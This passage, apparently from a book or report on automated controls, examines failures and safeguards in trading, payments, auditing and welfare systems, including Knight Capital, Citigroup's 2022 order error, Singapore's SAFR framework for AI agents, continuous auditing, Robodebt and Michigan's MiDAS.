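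Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to calm, because traders who expect one may rush to sell first. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day of trading and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the scheme. The two limits were close together, so anyone still holding shares after the first pause had reason to fear being unable to sell. The US limits are further apart, which should weaken this effect but does not remove it.

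### Knight Capital: no one assigned to the warnings

Market halts react to prices, so they are a poor defence against one firm's faulty software. Knight's trading on 1 August 2012 moved only 37 of the 154 affected stocks by more than 10%, so Knight itself needed to stop the trading.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server and no one checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once turned it on. Power Peg had originally stopped once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and did not retest the function.

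When trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled. The two components therefore disagreed about whether anything was left to buy or sell, but no comparator checked one against the other. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Even a simple control of this kind could have stopped the router once a customer's order for 1,000 shares had led to trades in 1,001.

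From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. No procedure made anyone responsible for acting on them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing linked that limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise automatic alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second and $500 million after about three and a half minutes. Knight could not have run the whole firm on a $2 million limit, but it could have set an automatic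 stop at $500 million. The loss by then would have been about $35 million if it had grown in proportion to the positions.

Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Returning to the previous version is a common fallback after a bad software release, but here the previous version contained the fault, so those seven servers began sending endless orders too. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, but the SEC found that technical staff had no clear guidance on when to do so.

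Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013). The SEC also criticised the firm's narrow response to earlier mistakes. After the loss from test data in 2011, Knight had changed the system involved without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

Almost ten years later, Citigroup's London trading company had many of the controls that Knight lacked, and they stopped most of a very large mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the company, and according to its *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed the value into the field for the number of index units. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, about 7,650 times the intended value.

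The order system showed 711 warnings in a single window, and the trader had to scroll down to see more than the first 18 lines. Of these warnings, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft, according to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*. The system allowed the trader to dismiss all the soft warnings without reading them, and the trader did so. A second window then showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

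| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trader loads the basket | none | $444 billion |
| Two hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Seven orders blocked on entering the trading system | about $7 billion | $189 billion |
| 242 orders suspended during trading | $163 billion | about $26 billion |

The trading algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, so only $1.4 billion had been sold when the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10, 14 minutes after the first warnings. Automatic controls had stopped about 94% of the basket, but what got through was still 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

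The most important missing control was a hard limit on the value of a whole basket, which Citigroup's New York desk had had since 2013. The London desk had a limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket, but the average order in the mistaken basket was worth only about $1.3 billion. When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended live orders. Two years later it still had not reviewed the setting, which may by then have been far too loose.

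Human monitors did no better. The team that normally monitored the trades had handed its duties to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the mistake, because of planned leave. That desk escalated none of the 284 information alerts or the suspensions. A separate risk team's software filtered out all but eight of the information alerts. The risk team e-mailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

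Better wording alone might not have prevented the sale. The 711 warnings were badly presented, but the second window showed one clear and absurd number, and the trader accepted that too. Both times, the person checking the entry was the one who had made the mistake. A colleague who did not know what the trader had meant to type would have had a better chance of noticing the $196 billion figure.

### Holding a customer's payment

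A bank faces the same problem when its fraud model flags a payment that the customer has authorised. If a criminal has persuaded the customer to pay, asking for confirmation achieves little, because the customer wants the payment to go through. The criminal may also have told them what to say when the bank calls.

UK law used to require banks to complete most payments by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can hold a payment for up to four business days after receiving the order, if it needs the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. This gives the bank time to find evidence that does not come from the customer. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reason and what they need to do, and it must cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

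Faster payments leave less time for human review. In the EU, an instant payment must arrive within ten seconds, which is too short for a telephone call. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and tell the payer the result before they authorise the transfer. The payer can still go ahead, so a mismatch works like a soft block.

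As in the earlier fraud example, even an accurate model stops mostly honest payments. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and a model flags 70% of those and 0.1% of honest payments. The bank then holds 70 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 honest ones, or roughly 14 honest payments for every fraud. If each fraud would have cost £2,000, stopping all 70 saves £140,000. The holds are therefore worthwhile only if the average false alarm does less than £140 of harm. If half the deceived customers insist on paying and the bank releases their money, that limit falls to £70.

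These rates are assumptions, and they are hard to replace with real ones from official statistics. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator has compared banks by the share of scam losses they refunded and by the value of scam payments they sent and received, but these measures do not count honest payments that banks held. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 each. A missed fraud therefore costs the banks money, while a false alarm mainly harms the customer, who may, for example, miss the deadline for a house purchase. Without figures on false alarms, no one outside a bank can tell whether it holds too many payments.

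Singapore has gone further for customers who refuse to believe they are being deceived. Since July 2025, police there have been able to order banks to restrict such a person's account for up to 30 days. This protects savings that a warning could not, but it overrules an adult about their own money and takes the final decision away from both the bank and the customer.

### AI agents that trade and pay

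An AI agent that makes payments or places trades can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for such agents called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS developed it with banks and financial technology companies. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is aimed at agents that take actions themselves, such as initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications, rather than only recommending them to a person.

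Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes a framework with three parts. The institution defines what the agent is authorised to do, assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and keeps records so that it can review and correct actions that turn out badly. The framework also addresses when to bring in a person, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the checks have to be automatic because agents can work faster than people can practically intervene.

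For example, an accounts department might let an agent pay invoices of up to £5,000 from approved suppliers. If the agent proposes to pay £4,000 to one of these suppliers but the account number differs from the one on file, the system holds the payment, even though the amount is within the agent's limit. An employee telephones the supplier on a number already on file, then releases or cancels the payment, and the system records the reason.

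Citigroup's mistake suggests testing any such limits against split payments. If the agent splits a £49,000 invoice into ten payments of £4,900, each one passes the £5,000 check, just as most of the trader's orders could pass a limit set for single orders. The institution therefore also needs a limit on the total for each supplier and each day. Knight's e-mails suggest checking whether a named person must respond to each escalation and what happens to the payment if no one does.

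SAFR is a proposal that institutions can ignore. Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Existing rules can still apply to agents, however. A US broker, for example, must apply its Rule 15c3-5 controls to an order whether a person or an agent produced it.

An institution also cannot tell from the limits on its own agents what other institutions' agents are doing. If many firms build agents on the same language model, the agents may misread the same news and sell together, or all stop and wait for a person at the same moment. As in 2010, each firm's safeguard could work as intended while the market lost its buyers, and only an exchange or regulator could see it happening.

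## Audit and accounting: mismatched records

The payment agent in the previous section held a £4,000 payment because the account number differed from the one on file. Accountants have long checked payments this way, by comparing records that different people made of the same event.

Double-entry bookkeeping is accounting's best-known way of comparing records, but one of the weakest. A bookkeeper enters every transaction as both a debit and a credit, and the two totals must be equal. If a clerk types £540 for a £450 electricity bill, the software posts £540 to both sides and the books still balance. Both entries come from the same keystrokes, so checking that the totals match can reveal a missing entry but not a wrong amount. The electricity company's statement would show the mistake because it comes from a separate source.

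### A three-way match

A company that buys goods usually has three records of each purchase. The purchase order states what it agreed to buy and at what price, the delivery note shows what arrived, and the invoice states what the supplier wants to be paid. In a three-way match, software compares all three before it releases the payment. Suppose a company orders 200 chairs:

| Record | Who is responsible for it | Quantity | Price each | Total |
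|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The company's buyer | 200 | £50.00 | £10,000 |
| Delivery note | The warehouse, which counts the chairs and corrects the note | 190 | none | none |
| Invoice | The supplier | 200 | £51.50 | £10,300 |

The company accepts prices up to 2% above the order. The invoice price is 3% above, and the quantity is also wrong, so the software sets the invoice aside as an exception. At the agreed price, the company owes £9,500 for the chairs it received, £800 less than the invoice. The ten missing chairs account for £515 of the difference, and the higher price of the other 190 accounts for £285.

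A majority vote would get the quantity wrong, because the order and the invoice both show 200 chairs. The supplier probably prepared the invoice from the order, and only the warehouse counted the chairs. The match therefore uses comparators instead of a voter, checking the invoiced quantity against the delivery note and the invoiced price against the order.

To clear the exception, an accounts clerk asks the buyer about the price and the warehouse about the count. If the buyer agreed to an increase, someone with authority over prices amends the order. Otherwise the supplier has to correct the invoice. The clerk should not be able to change the order, because a clerk with a long queue could then clear every exception by copying the invoice's figures into the order. Afterwards, no one comparing the records would see that they had differed.

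A supplier who learns that the tolerance is 2% can overcharge by 1.9% on every invoice without causing an exception. On £5 million of purchases a year, that comes to about £95,000. The company can catch this by adding up the small differences for each supplier. It should also cap the tolerance in pounds, since 2% of a £1 million order is £20,000.

### Why different people keep the records

Under segregation of duties, no one person controls every stage of a transaction. One employee orders the chairs, another confirms their delivery, and neither approves the payment or adds new suppliers to the system. Companies usually describe this as a defence against fraud, but it also keeps the records independent. An employee who did all these jobs could invent a supplier, order chairs from it, confirm that they had arrived and approve the invoice, and the three records would match.

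Collusion defeats the arrangement, because if the buyer and the warehouse supervisor split the proceeds, they can produce matching records for chairs that never arrived. The company then needs evidence that neither of them controls, such as a stock count by people from another site.

A shared data source can do the same damage without any dishonesty. If the warehouse's receiving screen already shows the ordered quantity, a busy worker may press "confirm" without counting, and the delivery record is then only a copy of the order. Some companies hide the ordered quantity so that the worker has to count, which takes longer but gives the software an independent count to compare with the order.

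Auditors can make this mistake too. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. According to the Financial Times, its auditor, EY, failed for more than three years to ask a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold there. EY relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, which supported the company's books, although only the bank could confirm whether the money was there.

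### Testing every transaction

Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of transactions because no one could examine them all by hand. Software can apply the same test to every transaction, a practice called continuous auditing. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing* (Svanberg, 2025) traces the practice to work published in 1989 and 1991. The main purpose of continuous auditing is to find exceptions for a company's internal auditors to follow up.

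Suppose a company makes a million payments a year, of which 1,000 are faulty. A random sample of 200 payments would contain no faulty ones about 82% of the time. A software rule that flags 90% of faulty payments and 2% of sound ones would, if run on every payment, flag 900 faulty payments and 19,980 sound ones, so only about one flagged payment in 23 would be faulty. At 15 minutes each, the 20,880 flagged payments would take 5,220 hours to investigate, roughly a year's work for three people. If run only on the sample, the same rule would flag about four payments.

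More rules make this worse. If the company ran ten rules that each wrongly flagged 2% of sound payments, and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 183,000 of them. Rare faults and imperfect rules would produce this queue every year, so an engineer could not shrink it with a single fix, unlike the lender's backlog after a data fault.

Testing every payment also gives the auditor a list of 20,880 suspicious items, whereas an auditor who samples never learns about most faulty payments. If an item on that list later turns out to be fraudulent, the auditor will have trouble explaining why no one looked at it.

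### Ranking the exceptions

One answer is to score each transaction and investigate only those above a threshold. Svanberg proposes using the threshold to control how many exceptions reach the auditors. If the company's staff can investigate 2,000 exceptions and the highest-scoring 2,000 include 600 of the faulty payments, 30% of their investigations find a faulty payment, compared with about 4% if they picked exceptions at random.

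The other 300 faulty payments that the rule flagged are among 18,880 exceptions that no one opens. The company can estimate how many it is missing by investigating a random 200 of these exceptions, which would turn up about three faulty payments on average. The estimate would be rough, but without it the company has no information about what its ranking misses.

Exceptions should be ranked by the amount of money at stake as well as the probability of error. An exception with a 90% chance of being a £50 error has an expected value of £45, while one with a 2% chance of being a £100,000 error has an expected value of £2,000, so ranking by expected value would put the second one first. But a thief could stay low in this ranking by keeping each payment small, so the company should group payments by supplier before ranking them.

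Auditors' own judgements can be exceptions too. Issa and Kogan (2014), in *A predictive ordered logistic regression model as a tool for quality review*, looked for internal auditors' risk assessments that departed from the normal pattern, and for a way to prioritise them. Ordered logistic regression suits ratings such as low, medium and high, because it uses their order. In its standard form, the probability that a case receives rating k or lower is

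P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αₖ − βx))),

where x describes the case, β is the weight on that description, and αₖ marks the boundary above rating k. Suppose a warehouse has had several thefts, and the model gives a 5% chance of a low rating, 15% of medium and 80% of high. If an auditor rated the risk as low, a supervisor should probably look at that assessment early.

The model learns patterns from past assessments. If all but one of the company's auditors underrate the same risk, their ratings will fit the pattern, and the auditor who notices the risk will look like the exception. The supervisor should therefore ask for that auditor's reasons before changing the rating.

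When a payment breaks several rules, the system needs a way to combine the evidence from them. Li, Chan and Kogan (2016), in *Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment*, used belief functions, which combine evidence while leaving some belief undecided. Suppose a payment's Sunday date gives 0.6 support to the suspicion of fraud and its amount, just below the approval limit, gives 0.5, leaving 0.4 and 0.5 undecided. If the two are independent, the combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. If the second rule had instead flagged payments outside office hours, it would only have repeated the first, and 0.8 would be too high.

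A company can improve such scores more easily than a lender can improve its credit models, because an auditor can usually find out whether a payment was faulty, even one the system scored low, by calling the supplier or checking the stock.

### Auditors who discount the machine

Estimates are harder to check because there is no outside record to compare them with. A bank has to estimate how much it will lose on its loans, and its managers may prefer a low figure because it raises reported profit. The auditor often asks a specialist for a second estimate, and audit firms are building AI systems to do this work.

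Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested whether auditors treat evidence from human specialists and from an AI system alike. In the experiment, as described in an earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, 170 senior auditors from the four largest firms received a case about a fictional bank whose allowance for loan losses appeared too low. Their firm's evidence indicated that the bank had overstated its earnings by up to $28 million. Some auditors learned that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from its AI system. The figures and the assurances about their reliability were the same for both groups.

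The experiment also varied how the bank's managers had valued the property behind the loans. In one version they applied market data in a uniform way, and in the other they relied on the judgement of loan officers. The auditors then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figure:

| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
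| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors with AI evidence proposed an adjustment about 43% smaller than auditors with the same evidence from people. When the method relied on loan officers, it made no significant difference whether the evidence came from AI or people. Both groups rated the bank's evidence more highly when its method was more systematic, but only auditors with AI evidence proposed significantly smaller adjustments as a result.

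A systematic method can still be biased. The audit firm used three property price indices, while the bank used only the two that gave the highest values. Dropping the third index biased the valuation of every property upward, even though the bank applied the same method to all of them. The auditors had all seen which indices each side used.

The result is less certain than the table suggests. The draft excluded 29 people who had answered questions about the case incorrectly, and the combined effect of source and method was not statistically significant with them included. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, and auditors with more experience of it may behave differently. The $28 million was also only a possible misstatement, so a smaller adjustment was not necessarily a mistake. The published version still reports the same general pattern.

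How a firm describes its algorithm can also affect how much auditors rely on it. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, told some auditors that their firm's algorithm learned from new data and others that it was fixed. The algorithm's estimate of a patent's value conflicted with the client's. When economic conditions were uncertain, auditors who were told the algorithm learned gave its estimate more weight and proposed larger adjustments. In a second experiment, people acting as accounting managers showed the same preference for the learning algorithm when making their own estimates.

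An article from the researcher's university, Gies College of Business (2025), advises firms to be open about how adaptable and uncertain their systems are and who oversees them. This is sensible, because a description can make auditors trust an algorithm more without making it more accurate. A firm could test whether that trust is justified by giving auditors past estimates with known outcomes, including some the algorithm got wrong.

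### What audit regulators expect

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of US public companies, has updated two standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic records. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. If an auditor uses software to pick out transactions for investigation, the PCAOB expects the auditor to determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weak controls.

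Considering exceptions together matters when there are thousands of them. For example, if one supplier overcharges by $30 on each of 400 invoices and every overcharge falls within the matching tolerance, the pattern suggests that the tolerance needs to change, even though the $12,000 total may be trivial for a large company.

These amendments do not deal specifically with AI, according to the Federal Register (2024) notice. In November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed a research project on data and technology but no project for an AI standard. PCAOB staff plan to issue guidance on what the PCAOB calls "super intelligence", covering its use by companies in their accounts and by auditors in their work.

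The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards that many countries use. On 5 August, the IAASB (2026) announced proposed changes to three of them, on audit evidence, analytical procedures and auditors' responses to risk. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. In its work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims to issue final standards in the last quarter of 2027.

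The IAASB has also begun to publish guides on AI tools. *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), an article by the accounting firm Grant Thornton Malta, says that the first came out in November and adds no new requirements. A guide on how audit teams should use and oversee the tools is due in 2027.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) in March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance distinguishes three risks: that a tool's output is wrong, that an auditor misuses a good output, and that the firm's method breaches auditing standards even when the tool works and auditors use it as instructed.

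One of its examples involves common-cause failure. An auditor asks an AI tool to assess each of a company's controls separately and then combine the results. No one tells it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so it may rate the whole set too highly. Five controls may each pass their own test but together offer little protection against a manager who can switch them all off.

The FRC also treats the human reviewer as a source of error. An agent may need a person to decide at certain points whether it continues, and the guidance warns that automation bias or a lack of technical knowledge can lead that person to decide wrongly. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists human review alongside system design, certification of the tool, and staff education and governance, and leaves the amount of each to professional judgement.

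According to the guidance, a language model can critique another component's output, and agentic systems often have one model play several roles. Such a critic may make many of the same mistakes it is meant to catch, as with the exam questions described earlier.

Apparently no one has published a test in which several language models did the same audit work and an auditor decided the cases where they disagreed. Such a test would also have to examine the cases where they agreed. Suppose three models search 1,000 contracts for hidden leases and disagree about 100. If all three miss the same 12 leases among the other 900, an auditor who reads only the disputed contracts will find none of them. An auditor who also read a random 100 of the other 900 would still miss all 12 about a quarter of the time. The researchers would do better to plant leases in the contracts, as the lender could plant errors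 in its files.

### Robodebt

Companies usually hold a payment while someone investigates a mismatch. Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, instead treated mismatches as debts. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared annual income from tax records with the income people had reported every fortnight while receiving benefits.

If the annual figure was higher, the agency asked the person to explain. If they did not reply, or could not produce payslips that were sometimes years old, the system could divide their annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and calculate a debt from those averages.

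Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The system averages her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 for each fortnight on benefits and owes A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

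Both records were right. The tax record showed how much she earned in the year, and her reports showed when she earned it. The averaging created the conflict. One-year and two-year credit models can similarly appear to disagree when both are correct.

Before the scheme, staff investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the agency had handled about 20,000 cases a year this way and expected about 783,000 in 2016–17 under the new system. The agency could not have examined that many by hand, so it moved the work of finding evidence to the people who would owe the money. By default it treated the average as true, and it no longer had its staff obtain the fortnightly figures before demanding repayment.

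In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard appeals overruled the system, deciding that averaging income could not prove a debt. Their decisions helped the people who had appealed. The government did not appeal against those decisions, but it kept income averaging as the default for everyone else until late 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In July 2023, a royal commission reported that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". According to figures the commission received, the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

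### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency treated many mismatches between records as fraud. Its automated system, MiDAS, started in October 2013 and compared claimants' reports with information from employers. In some cases it spread a worker's wages evenly over three months, so someone who worked for the first six weeks and claimed benefits for the rest appeared to be hiding income.

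Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two sets of wage figures cannot show. The system sent claimants a questionnaire and could issue a fraud finding if they did not answer within ten days. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest.

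Failure to answer was poor evidence that someone had been overpaid. Suppose the system flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 were overpaid. If 80 of those 100 and 540 of the other 900 fail to answer, only 13% of the non-responders were overpaid, hardly more than the 10% among everyone flagged. Explaining by phone was also difficult, and the state's Auditor General reported in 2016 that most calls to the agency's help line went unanswered.

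The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in 2017:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these come to about 44,000 wrong findings. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference between the two rows. Nearly half the findings were wrong even when staff were involved.

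Michigan law now forbids the agency to find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted deliberately. This check was missing in 2013, but the 44% suggests that it will work only if the employee obtains evidence the computer did not have, such as weekly pay records from the employer.
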